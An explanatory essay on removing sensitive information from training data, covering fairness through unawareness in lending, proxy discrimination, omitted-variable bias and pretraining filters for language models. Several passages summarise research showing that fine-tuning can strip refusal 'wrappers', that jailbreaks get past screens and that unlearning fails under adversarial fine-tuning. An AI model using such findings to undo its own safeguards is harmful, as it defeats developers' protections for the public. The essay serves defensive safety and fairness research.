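# Removing sensitive content from training: when a model's ignorance helps and when it does harm

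## What can be removed from training, and the case for removing it

Developers try to control an AI system by removing training material they fear it would misuse, such as a person's race, insulting language or instructions for making a weapon. The practice developed separately in two fields. In automated decision-making, such as lending and hiring, it follows from anti-discrimination law, which requires decision-makers to disregard certain personal characteristics. Among developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, it began as a way to clean up web text and has since become a safeguard against misuse. Researchers in both fields have found that removal sometimes works as intended and sometimes leaves the harm in place or adds to it.

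Suppose a US mortgage lender wants software to score loan applications. Its records of past loans list each borrower's income, debts, address, repayment and race. Federal rules require mortgage lenders to collect data on race so that regulators can monitor lending. But the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* forbids lenders to consider race in any aspect of a credit transaction, with narrow exceptions. So the lender deletes the race column before it builds the system. Race is a protected attribute, which means a personal characteristic on which law or ethics restricts decisions. Researchers call withholding such an attribute "fairness through unawareness".

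Before training a language model, developers often delete web pages that contain toxicity, meaning insulting, threatening, obscene or identity-attacking language. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filtering that removed not-safe-for-work material and sensitive personal data from the training text. OpenAI also reported in 2026 that, for GPT-5.6, safety classifiers helped prevent or reduce the use of harmful or sensitive content.

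The lender and the developer both reason that a system cannot misuse information it never had, but they remove different kinds of information.

### Inputs, training text and concepts

The lender removes one input, the applicant's race, which the system would otherwise receive for every decision. Race is absent both when the lender builds the system and when the system assesses a new applicant. The system still receives all the other information about the applicant.

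When a language-model developer removes text from training, it changes what the model learns but not what people later give it to read. Unlike a lender, which controls its own application form, the developer doesn't control what the public writes. Users can type abuse into a chat window, and a company that moderates a forum may give the model little else to read.

Engineers can also try to remove a concept from a model that has already been trained on the full data. They alter its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text) so that it can no longer use some subject or idea. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, treats this "concept erasure" as a distinct method. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues,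 2025) explains a related technique, circuit breaking, in detail. Engineers use a set of harmful texts and a set of benign texts to train small add-on modules. They train the modules to keep the activations from benign texts unchanged and to push the activations from harmful texts into directions at right angles to the original ones. They hope this will scramble the model's processing of the harmful subject and leave the rest alone.

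A finding about removing inputs, training text or concepts may not apply to the other two. A developer can delete race exactly when it is recorded in one column, but toxicity has no clear boundary, so the developer has to rely on software that makes mistakes. If a lender's system still discriminates without the race column, one likely cause is that other columns about the same applicant correlate with race. That is little evidence about whether a language model could work out virology from pages about cooking. If an attacker recovers a concept that engineers had erased from a model, the concept may have remained in the model's parameters. A model that never read the relevant text has no such knowledge to recover, so someone would have to teach it the subject.

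### How developers train a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model goes through a very large body of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next at each point. The penalty for each token, called the loss, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. The training software adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss, and repeats this over billions of tokens or more. Developers don't choose the resulting abilities one by one. To lower its loss on chemistry papers and abusive forum threads, the model has to learn some chemistry and how people abuse each other. The resulting base model continues any text it is given but does not reliably answer questions or decline requests.

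Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model by continuing to train it on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Models usually learn to refuse harmful requests during post-training. Once the model is in use, developers can add hidden instructions to each conversation and run separate classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs.

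Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, compare these points of control by how deeply they change the model. They call the changes from pretraining filters fundamental, those from post-training persistent, and those from run-time controls superficial. Deeper changes are harder to revise. A developer can rewrite a hidden instruction in an afternoon, but must retrain the model from scratch to change a pretraining filter's effect.

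### How filters select text

A pretraining filter uses a word list or a classifier to remove documents or single tokens before pretraining. A word list is the simplest approach. C4, a widely used collection of web text, excludes every page that contained any entry on a public list of "bad words". Such a list is easy to apply and anyone can inspect it, but it removes a court report that quotes a slur as well as a threat that uses one.

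A classifier learns to score documents from examples labelled by people or other models, and the developer deletes every document that scores above a chosen threshold. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) used the Perspective API, a toxicity classifier trained on comments from online forums. It scores text from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely to be toxic). Its documentation suggests thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose. On the C4 dataset, a threshold of 0.95 removed about 2% of the data, while a threshold of 0.3 removed 39%. Longpre and colleagues warn that they call a document toxic when the classifier flags it, and that a human reader might disagree. The same warning applies to most of this literature.

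Two measures describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of the unwanted text that it removes, and precision is the share of the removed text that was unwanted. Suppose a developer has a million pages, 10,000 of them toxic, and the filter deletes 20,000 pages, of which 9,000 are toxic. Recall is 90%, but precision is only 45%, because the filter also deleted 11,000 harmless pages. Those are only about 1% of all the harmless pages. When unwanted material is rare, even a small error rate on everything else can account for most of what a filter removes. Lowering the threshold for removal generally raises recall and lowers precision.

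Developers have found ways to reduce this trade-off. O'Brien and colleagues combined both sorts of filter to keep a model from learning facts relevant to biological weapons. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject, then searched the training text for those terms. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of the terms to need further checking. A classifier checked the rest and removed those that scored above a threshold. Because the classifier ran on so few documents, the whole procedure used less than 1% of the computation that training required.

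Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens, so a developer can keep the rest of a page that contains one bad sentence. In one version, the unwanted tokens stay in the model's context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank placeholder replaces them, which hides the content completely but leaves gaps in the text.

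Toxicity filters have to be judged by how they affect both a model's ability to detect toxic text and its tendency to generate it. Longpre and colleagues test detection by fine-tuning a model on texts that people have labelled and scoring its answers on new ones. They test generation by giving the model the beginning of a text and measuring how often a classifier flags the continuation as toxic. A chatbot company wants a model that generates little toxic text, while a forum's moderators want one that detects it well and may not care whether it could write an insult. A filter that reduces toxic generation can also make detection worse, so experiments on toxicity filters report the two separately.

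### Why remove material and not correct the model afterwards

The strongest reason for filtering a language model's training data is that post-training often hides a capability without erasing it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied this in small models whose abilities they could specify exactly. One model could count how often a certain letter occurred in a string, and the researchers fine-tuned it to count a different letter. They could arrange the examples so that the two counts always differed by the same number, *q*. A model can then get every example right by keeping its old skill and adding *q*. The fine-tuned model computes *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *f* is the original skill, unchanged, and *g* is a thin "wrapper" around it.

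Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically produced wrappers of this kind. Removing a few weights or neurons, or training the model a little further, could bring the old skill back. A company may therefore remove a safety wrapper without noticing, even when it is adapting the model to a harmless task.

These were toy settings, although the researchers found supporting evidence in language models trained on simple stories. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of open problems, notes that fine-tuning sometimes adds new capabilities and treats the depth of its effects as unsettled. Still, fine-tuning often leaves a model's existing knowledge in place, which is a concern for developers who rely on refusals. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety Pretraining* that "alignment is not unlearning". Rathi and Radford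 extend the point to methods that try to remove the knowledge directly, since current unlearning techniques tend to fail after an adversary fine-tunes the model for a few steps.

The argument is strongest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Once someone has a copy, the developer cannot monitor its use, prevent fine-tuning or recall it. The developer of a closed model controls the parameters and can screen conversations, but people do find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get past the screens. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in 2026 that refusals and classifiers leave the stored knowledge intact, and that controlling what a model knows would be more robust. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic had already tried this in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They used a classifier to find harmful text about chemical,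 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed it, and pretrained models from scratch on the rest.

Anthropic also calls filtering "a blunt instrument", because it produces a single model with fixed abilities. A newer approach tries to steer what the model learns about a subject into a small set of parameters that the developer can later remove. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that this can produce two models, one with the capability for trusted users and one without it for everyone else.

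The lender's reasons for removing race are simpler. If the score depends only on the remaining columns, two applicants with the same entries in those columns get the same score, whatever their race. The lender can prove this by showing which inputs the system takes. Instructing a system that receives race to ignore it, however thoroughly, would not give the same assurance.

### The four premises

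These reasons favour acting early. They do not establish that removal will prevent the harm, or that its price will be low. For that, the case needs four premises:

1. No other source: nothing left in the data supplies what the developer removed.
2. No good use: the system needs the material only for the harmful behaviour.
3. Precision: the filter takes out little else.
4. Lasting ignorance: the material does not return through prompts, search or further training.

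Deleting information from training may change very little if the model can still get it from another source. In lending, that source may be a proxy, a permitted piece of information that correlates with the withheld one and can stand in for it, as an address can for race. US law deals with only part of this problem. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not make lenders liable for unequal results alone. The credit rules in force since July 2026 still forbid neutral-looking criteria that serve as proxies, but only where the lender designs or applies them intending to favour or disfavour a group. In text, the information may remain in scattered fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from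 phrases that happened to occur in English documents.

Whether the material has a good use depends on the job. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* generally bar lenders from asking about race, but allow the question when a lender is testing its own compliance, since it is hard to find racial discrimination in records that omit race. A language model may need examples of abuse to recognise abuse, and Rathi and Radford take seriously the worry that it may need some knowledge of a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it properly. Deciding what people have no good use for also has a political side. Ball and Hackemann warn that the filters that remove weapons research would work equally well for a government that wanted to remove historical events.

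The lender can easily remove only what it needs to, by deleting one column. Removing text that precisely requires good labels across a huge collection, which *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes as the critical challenge for the whole method. Maini and colleagues worry in particular that a filter for violent and hateful content can also remove historical accounts of lynching and the Holocaust.

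It is harder to keep a language model ignorant than a credit-scoring model. Each loan application arrives without the race column, so the credit-scoring model doesn't see that information after training either. A filtered chatbot may have a search tool, or a user may paste a scientific paper into the prompt, and anyone who has the model's parameters can train it on the missing documents. O'Brien and colleagues observe that a person with the same search tool could have looked the material up directly, so a model that merely repeats it adds little danger. This argument is weaker if the model can also explain what it finds.

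Strengthening one premise can weaken another. To catch stray fragments that might serve as another source of the sensitive content, a developer has to lower the filter's threshold, which also removes more material on history and medicine.

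## Leaving out a protected attribute that other data reveal

Researchers who study automated decisions were the first to test whether a system can infer what its developer removed from the data that remain. Systems in lending, advertising and medicine often can. The resulting harm depends on how well the remaining data identify a person's group, which varies greatly.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) formally defines this policy as fairness through unawareness. Let *A* stand for the protected attributes, *X* for everything else the system receives about a person, and *Ŷ* for its prediction. A system meets the standard if it computes *Ŷ* from *X* without explicitly using *A*. Kusner and colleagues grant that the definition has a "compelling simplicity", but *X* may contain information about *A* that nobody notices at first, and the definition doesn't limit what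 the model can infer from *X*.

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call unawareness, or leaving out the protected attribute, ineffective because of "redundant encodings", which are ways of predicting the attribute from other features. The simplest is a single proxy, such as a postcode, but an encoding can also be spread over hundreds of columns that each predict the attribute only weakly.

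In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) list redundant encoding among the discriminatory practices that a fair system should rule out. In redundant encoding, the decision-maker replaces an explicit test of group membership with one that is equivalent in practice. Their best-known example is redlining, the refusal of financial services to whole neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or people of colour. They expected online records to make the problem worse. They argued that deleting the "sex" and "interested in" fields from a gay man's Facebook profile would almost surely not hide that he is gay, because an earlier study had predicted whether men were gay from the sexual preferences of their male friends. The user, the advertiser and the advertising network may all be unaware that such an encoding exists.

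### How much of a gap survives

Suppose a lender has records of 500 past applications from group A and 500 from group B. Its staff approved 70% of group A and 40% of group B. The applicants live in a town with two postcodes, where 90% of group A live in one and 90% of group B live in the other. Within each group, staff approved the same share of applicants in both postcodes. The lender now deletes the group column and trains a model to predict approval from the postcode alone.

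In group A's postcode, staff approved 315 of the 450 applicants from group A and 20 of the 50 from group B. That makes 335 approvals out of 500, so the model gives everyone there a score of 67%. The same calculation gives everyone in group B's postcode 43%. The average score is then 0.9 × 67 + 0.1 × 43 = 64.6% for group A and 45.4% for group B. The gap between the groups is still 19.2 points, down from 30, even though the model was trained without the group column.

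More generally, if a proxy places a share *p* of each of two equal groups correctly, the remaining gap is (2*p* − 1)² times the original. The factor 2*p* − 1 is squared because mixing the groups shrinks the gap twice, first when the model learns an average for each postcode and again when people from both groups receive that average. A proxy that is right for two-thirds of people would leave only 3.3 points. If the postcode and the lender's other columns together placed 99% of people in the correct group, 28.8 points would remain. Weak proxies therefore preserve little of the gap, but a lender that keeps adding columns can end up with almost all of it.

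These figures are average scores. If the lender approves everyone who scores above 50%, it approves everyone in group A's postcode and nobody in group B's. That means approving 90% of group A and 10% of group B, a gap of 80 points, far wider than the one its staff produced. This can happen without anyone at the lender intending it, because training reduces the model's errors in predicting past approvals, and the postcode helps predict them.

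### Facebook's audience tool

A legal settlement let researchers test this on a large commercial system. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool took a list of people from an advertiser and found other users who resembled them. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued the company in 2018 over discrimination in housing advertisements. In the March 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed that for housing, credit and job advertisements the tool would ignore users' age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, "interested in" field and ZIP code, an obvious proxy for protected attributes. It named the modified version Special Ad Audiences.

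Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, compared the two tools. They drew up lists of 10,000 people from public voter records, which include each voter's sex and age and, in North Carolina, race. They gave the same list to both tools, ran the same advertisement to both resulting audiences, and looked at who saw it. When everyone on the list was a woman, women made up 96.1% of the people reached through the original tool and 91.2% of those reached through the modified one. When everyone was a man, men made up over 99% and over 95%, respectively. The results for age were similar, with lists of people aged 18 to 24 producing audiences with an average age of about 22 under either tool.

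Facebook does not report the race of people who see an advertisement, so the researchers took two further lists, of 900,000 Black and 900,000 white voters, and used Facebook's forecasts of audience size to estimate how much of each list an audience contained. Starting from 10,000 Black voters, the modified tool produced an audience that included 62.3% of the reachable people on the Black list and 12.3% of those on the white list, compared with 61.0% and 16.0% for the original tool. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 separate samples of each race, the modified tool's skew was slightly smaller than the original's. They call the evidence on race suggestive because most people in these audiences did not appear in the voter records.

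They also acted as an employer looking for people similar to its current staff, using a list of Facebook's own employees. The modified tool's audience was 88% men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers.

Facebook's delivery system also adds its own skew after the audience is chosen. Within the same roughly balanced audience, an ad for supermarket jobs went mostly to women (72%) and one for jobs in artificial intelligence went mostly to men (66%). This skew does not explain why the two tools' audiences came out so alike, because the delivery system handles both. It does mean that deleting inputs from one component of a system leaves the other components unchanged.

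The experiment is strong evidence that the remaining data still encoded sex and age, but weaker evidence about lending. The tool's task was to find people similar to those on a list, so if the list consisted of women, other women were good matches. A credit model predicts repayment, so it would recover an applicant's sex only to the extent that this improved the prediction.

The result also bears on proposals to delete the proxies too. In August 2019 the US housing department proposed a rule under which a company could defend its model by showing that the inputs did not rely on close substitutes for protected attributes. Sapiezynski and colleagues object that the settlement took essentially the same approach. Checking one column at a time can also miss columns that look harmless individually but together form a proxy.

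### Race in medical images

Data that reveal a protected attribute are harder to spot in a chest x-ray than in a lender's records, which have column headings. Radiologists widely believed that no one could tell a patient's race from a chest x-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from large collections of scans. They measured success by the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of a group than to a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing yields an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for x-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. For chest x-rays, it stayed high when the researchers tested a model on scans from other hospitals.

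Gichoya and colleagues then looked for the proxy that the models were using to recognise race. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build reached only 0.65. They also could not trace the information to one part of the image, since in most cases a ninth of it worked almost as well as the whole. The models still recognised race in some images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were x-rays. The team concluded that it may be impossible in medical imaging to remove the features that encode race and so make a model "colorblind".

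Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues learned more from simpler data. In *Bias in vital signs?* (2025), they tried to predict the recorded race of intensive-care patients from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. For 844 Black and 844 white patients, matched by age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness, their best model had an AUC of 0.74. Much of the information about race came from the pulse oximeter itself, a clip that measures oxygen by shining light through the skin and whose readings skin colour can affect. With the clip's readings, plus heart and breathing rates, the AUC was 0.72. It fell to 0.60 when the researchers instead used oxygen levels measured through a line in an artery.

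Both teams trained their models to predict race, so their results show only that a model could learn it. A model trained to find pneumonia might ignore race entirely. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) trained models only to diagnose disease, froze everything except the last stage, and retrained that stage to predict age, race and sex. The retrained stage served as a probe, a simple classifier that tests whether a model's internal activations encode a concept. The frozen models had encoded all three attributes. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) found the same in a general-purpose chest x-ray model, which also missed disease more often in female, younger and Black patients. These findings do not prove that encoding race caused the model to miss disease more often in Black patients.

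In other studies, models were less able to detect race. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), models predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart but did poorly on race. Their limited success on race seemed to come from other characteristics that differ between racial groups, and it transferred poorly to another institution. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) reports that training on altered copies of the images, called image augmentation, reduced models' detection of race and improved fairness. Hiding a patient's race from a model may therefore not be impossible, but a developer would have to test each kind of data before assuming that it does so.

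### When a correlated variable becomes a wrongful proxy

Almost everything about a person correlates with race or sex to some degree. A ban on every correlated variable would leave a lender with very little information for judging applicants, so researchers and courts have tried to define which ones count as proxies.

In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) count a program as using a proxy for a protected attribute when some intermediate step in the program is strongly associated with that attribute and influences the output. Their example is a bank in a town with two mostly Black and two mostly white ZIP codes. If the bank refuses everyone in the two mostly Black ZIP codes, it is using a proxy for race. If it refuses everyone in one mostly Black and one mostly white ZIP code, perhaps because both are city districts, it is not using a proxy,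 even though it could have inferred race from ZIP code.

In one example from Datta and colleagues, a bank hides its discrimination by race. In white ZIP codes it approves applicants who are keen on a loan and refuses the others. In Black ZIP codes it refuses the keen applicants and approves those who are unlikely to accept the offer. Approval rates can then be equal across races, so comparing them would not reveal the discrimination, but an auditor who could inspect the program would find a step that sorts applicants by race. Datta and colleagues leave it to people to judge whether a given use of a proxy is wrong, because the law excuses some proxies on grounds of business necessity.

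In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) compares existing definitions of proxy discrimination and breaks them into elements, including how accurately a variable can recreate the protected attribute, whether the system uses that variable, and whether the decisions end up associated with the attribute. Tschantz treats several of these elements as matters of degree and concludes that no single definition is clearly right. An auditor who relied on correlation alone could go "proxy fishing" and label a great many features as proxies.

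The disagreement has practical consequences, as Hellman (2025) shows with two cases in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*. In one, a life insurer is legally barred from using genetic information, but its model uses applicants' membership in a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. In the other, a bank's model has no data on race but uses ZIP codes to predict repayment, so it rejects a disproportionate number of Black and Latino applicants.

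The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz call a variable a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected attribute. That definition covers the support group and the postcode in the worked example above, where where someone lived made no difference within a group. It does not cover the ZIP codes in Hellman's bank example, because real ZIP codes also reflect wealth and income and would still help to predict repayment among people of the same race. The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson instead calls a variable a proxy if a history of discrimination explains why it picks out the people it does. By that test, the ZIP code is a proxy and the support group probably isn't.

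Under US constitutional law, the test is intention. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans for civil-service jobs at a time when nearly 98% of veterans were men. The Court held that this was not sex discrimination unless legislators had adopted the preference because of its effect on women. By this standard, neither of Hellman's cases involves a proxy, and hardly any machine-learning system would, since the software picks up correlations that nobody intended it to use. The US credit rules of July 2026 also require intent, so a lender whose model comes to rely on postcodes without anyone intending it would seem to escape their ban on proxies.

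Hellman thinks that asking whether something is a proxy means asking whether to treat it like the protected attribute. The answer depends on why the law protects that attribute. On her account, the law does so because treating people differently by race or sex tends to demean them, and a variable is a proxy if it is causally connected to the attribute and using it sends a similar message. Rejecting graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, therefore counts as a proxy for rejecting women, whether or not anyone intended it. Favouring applicants whose parents did not go to college does not count as a proxy for race, even if a university does it to admit more Black and Latino students. She finds the ZIP code a harder case, but the public memory of redlining makes it a plausible proxy.

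Engineers have a harder problem than finding correlations. They can use software to measure how well a postcode predicts race and how much it changes a credit score, but those measurements don't show whether to apply Prince and Schwarcz's test or Johnson's, and the two tests lead to opposite conclusions about the same bank.

### What unawareness does achieve

In the worked example, deleting the attribute still cut the gap in average scores by about a third, from 30 points to 19.2. It also changed individual scores, because neighbours from different groups now receive the same score. The 50 members of group B who live in group A's postcode rise from 40% to 67%, while the 50 members of group A who live in the other postcode fall from 70% to 43%.

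Kusner and colleagues found a partial benefit from leaving out race and sex in data on 21,790 American law students. They predicted first-year grades from earlier grades and admission-test scores, once with race and sex included and once without. Leaving them out raised the typical error only slightly, from 0.873 to 0.894. They then used an assumed model of cause and effect to estimate what each student's record would have looked like if the student had been of another race. Predictions that are fair in this sense would be the same for both records. Both sets of predictions shifted, but those made without race and sex shifted less.

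Unawareness also rules out the crudest kind of discrimination, in which a system applies different rules to people because of their recorded group. An auditor can confirm this by checking that the attribute is not among the inputs. If it is, Datta and colleagues note, the auditor can read the code or change the attribute and see whether the output changes. Testing for proxies is harder, and the test that Datta and colleagues propose requires access to the program's inner workings, data on the population and someone to judge which proxy uses are acceptable.

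*Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (2023) describes unawareness as the only lawful approach where the law forbids using a protected attribute, as in lending. Researchers have also recently defended unawareness, although deleting an attribute can distort the weight a model gives to the remaining columns, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias.

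## Decisions that need the protected attribute

Some decisions have a good use for a protected attribute. A developer may need it to estimate how much education or income should count, and a medical risk calculator can give inaccurate estimates for whole groups of patients without it. In other cases, researchers have found that a system predicts almost as well without the attribute and treats the groups more equally.

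### How a missing column distorts the others

Omitted-variable bias arises in a regression when the estimates for the remaining variables shift to make up for a missing one. *Fairness-aware machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2017) uses this bias to explain how a model can discriminate without having the protected attribute.

Suppose an outcome *y* depends on a legitimate variable *x* and a protected attribute *s*:

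*y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x* + *b*₂*s*

An analyst who omits *s* fits a straight line to *x* and *y* alone. The slope of that line is the covariance of *x* and *y* (how far they rise and fall together) divided by the variance of *x* (how widely it is spread). Substituting the rule above for *y* gives:

slope = [*b*₁Var(*x*) + *b*₂Cov(*x*, *s*)] / Var(*x*) = *b*₁ + *b*₂*d*

Here *d* is Cov(*x*, *s*)/Var(*x*), the slope of a line that predicts *s* from *x*. Collecting more data doesn't reduce the error, *b*₂*d*, which is zero only if the attribute has no effect on the outcome or no linear relationship with *x*.

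A hypothetical firm pays $1,000 a month, plus $100 for each year of education, minus $500 if the worker belongs to a minority. Half the workers belong to the minority. They average 11 years of education, the other half average 13, and the variance of education across the workforce is 10. Because the groups are the same size, the covariance between education and minority status is a quarter of the difference between their averages, or (11 − 13)/4 = −0.5. Dividing by the variance gives *d* = −0.05, so the error is −500 × −0.05 = 25. A model trained without minority status will therefore add $125 for each year of education instead of $100.

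This happens because workers with little education are more often minority workers, whom the firm underpays. The model treats part of that underpayment as an effect of education. It sets pay at $1,450 for someone with 8 years of education and $2,450 for someone with 16. A rule that valued education correctly and cost the firm the same overall would set pay at $1,550 and $2,350. The blind model therefore underpays every worker with little education, which affects the minority more. It predicts an average gap of $250 between the groups, when their difference in education accounts for only $200.

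Žliobaitė's conclusion that deleting the attribute is likely to "amplify discrimination" is true if the comparison is with a rule that counts education correctly. But deletion is much better than the firm's actual practice. The real gap in average pay is $700, and the blind model removes $450 of the $500 penalty. The share of the penalty that remains is the squared correlation between the attribute and education, here 0.1. The same rule applies in the postcode example, where (2*p* − 1)² is the squared correlation between postcode and group. As in that example, adding columns that reveal group membership would preserve more of the penalty.

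The bias can also hurt a minority that is better educated than everyone else. If minority workers averaged two more years of education than the rest, *d* would be +0.05 and the blind model would add only $75 to pay for each year of education. Minority workers would then average $150 more in pay than the rest, when their education justified $200 more.

### Train then mask

Žliobaitė proposes including the attribute when estimating the model and then neutralising it. In the pay example, a regression on both education and group recovers the true figures of $100 for education and −$500 for group. The firm then replaces the group term with the same constant for everyone, which leaves a pay gap of $200.

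The choice of constant depends on whose pay the firm considers correct. A constant of zero gives everyone the majority's rate, and −$500 gives everyone the minority's. Žliobaitė suggests an average weighted by group size, which here is −$250. Everyone then receives $750 plus $100 per year of education, and the firm's total pay stays the same. The firm needs to know its past workers' groups to estimate this rule, but it can set a new worker's pay without asking which group they belong to.

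Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, call this approach "train then mask" and extend it to systems that make yes-or-no decisions. They train a classifier on every column, including the protected attribute. When they use the classifier, they enter the same value of the attribute for everyone, for example by treating all applicants as women. They then shift everyone's score by the amount that gives the most accurate decisions on a separate set of examples.

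They tried this on three public datasets covering income, credit risk and reoffending. The third comes from records about COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The table shows the results for a linear classifier. Each cell gives accuracy, then the gap, in percentage points, between the shares of the two groups that received the favourable prediction.

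| Data and protected attribute | All columns | Attribute deleted | Train then mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income, sex | 82.5%, 17.0 | 82.4%, 16.3 | 82.3%, 9.2 |
| German Credit, age | 75%, 26 | 73%, 23 | 74%, 19 |
| COMPAS, race | 76.8%, 35 | 76.5%, 22 | 76.6%, 20 |

Masking produced the smallest gap each time and barely reduced accuracy. On the COMPAS data, though, it improved on simple deletion by only two points.

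A smaller gap does not prove that the method corrected omitted-variable bias, so Ghili and colleagues also looked at how each model ranked people within the same group. Two women have the same recorded sex, so deleting the sex column should not reverse their order. If it does, the model is probably using other columns as proxies for sex. Deletion reversed 1.6% of such pairs in the income and credit data and 0.5% in the COMPAS data. Masking a linear model cannot reverse any, because it shifts every score in a group by the same amount. In neural networks, where the attribute can interact with other columns, deletion reversed 8% to 33% of pairs and masking reversed 6% to 26%.

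An invented admissions example from the same paper shows why equalising the groups' results would be a poor substitute. Four applicants from group A and four from group B apply to a college. One applicant from each group has a test score of 1400 and six extracurricular activities, but the college rejects the one from group A and admits the one from group B. Overall, it admits three applicants from group A and two from group B, because group A has much higher test scores. Equalising admission rates would reject more of group A and make the unfairness worse. A blind model would give test scores too little weight, because the college holds the higher-scoring group to a tougher standard. A model that includes group during training can separate that tougher standard from the value of the score.

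Train then mask works in theory only if the attribute shifts everyone's score without changing how much the other columns affect it. Suppose a year of education raised pay by $100 in one group and by $60 in the other. Four extra years would then add $400 or $240 to predicted pay, depending on which group the firm assigned to everyone, and the regression would give the firm no basis for choosing between them.

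The method also depends on how the analyst interprets the group coefficient. In the pay example, the $500 is prejudice by assumption. In a real firm's records, the coefficient would also reflect any other differences between the groups that aren't recorded in the columns, such as experience. If experience legitimately affects pay, masking would remove a justified difference along with the unjustified one.

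### When the same record means a different risk

Masking suits decisions in which a person's group should make no difference, but when risks differ by group even among people with the same record, it also discards information the decision needs.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) examines COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, which were calculated without considering the defendant's sex. Among people who scored seven, fewer than 50% of women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Across the range of scores, women reoffended about as often as men who scored two points lower. Women were therefore less likely to reoffend than men with the same criminal history.

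Whether this matters for a decision depends on the judge's threshold for detention. Corbett-Davies and Goel consider detention worthwhile when the probability of a crime exceeds the cost of detaining someone divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If preventing a crime is worth twice as much as detention costs, the threshold is 50%. A judge who detains everyone with a score of seven or above will then lock up some women whose risk is below the threshold. The judge could detain fewer people and protect the public equally well by taking sex into account. Corbett-Davies and Goel regard ignoring sex as discrimination against women, even if nobody is prejudiced, because the judge holds women to a stricter standard than men.

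The best-known legal challenge to the use of sex in these scores is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Eric Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS at his sentencing violated his right to due process because the tool took gender into account. The two sides disagreed about how it did so, because its developer treated the method as a trade secret. Wisconsin maintained that the tool gave men and women the same assessment and then compared each person with others of the same gender. The state's Supreme Court ruled against Loomis, finding that a tool that did not distinguish between men and women would misclassify both, and that using gender "promotes accuracy".

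The ruling leaves open whether the use of accurate statistics about gender would survive an equal protection challenge. Loomis had cited *Craig v. Boren*, a 1976 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The Court held that the state's statistics on young men's drinking did not justify the law. But that was an equal protection case, and Loomis did not make an equal protection claim, so the Wisconsin court did not have to decide the question. It also found that Loomis had not shown that the sentencing judge relied on gender.

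The strength of the argument for including sex depends on how well the outcome that the model predicts measures crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that the police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, such as drug use. A model that learns to predict arrests will then overstate the risk that Black defendants pose. Adding race might help it predict who gets arrested without helping it predict who commits a crime. Deleting race would not correct the records either, since criminal history would still reflect the arrests. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less affected by this problem.

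Uneven policing can also make a past arrest better evidence of future crime in one group than in another. If the outcome itself is measured accurately, an analyst can fit a separate model for each group. That requires the attribute both to train the models and to use them.

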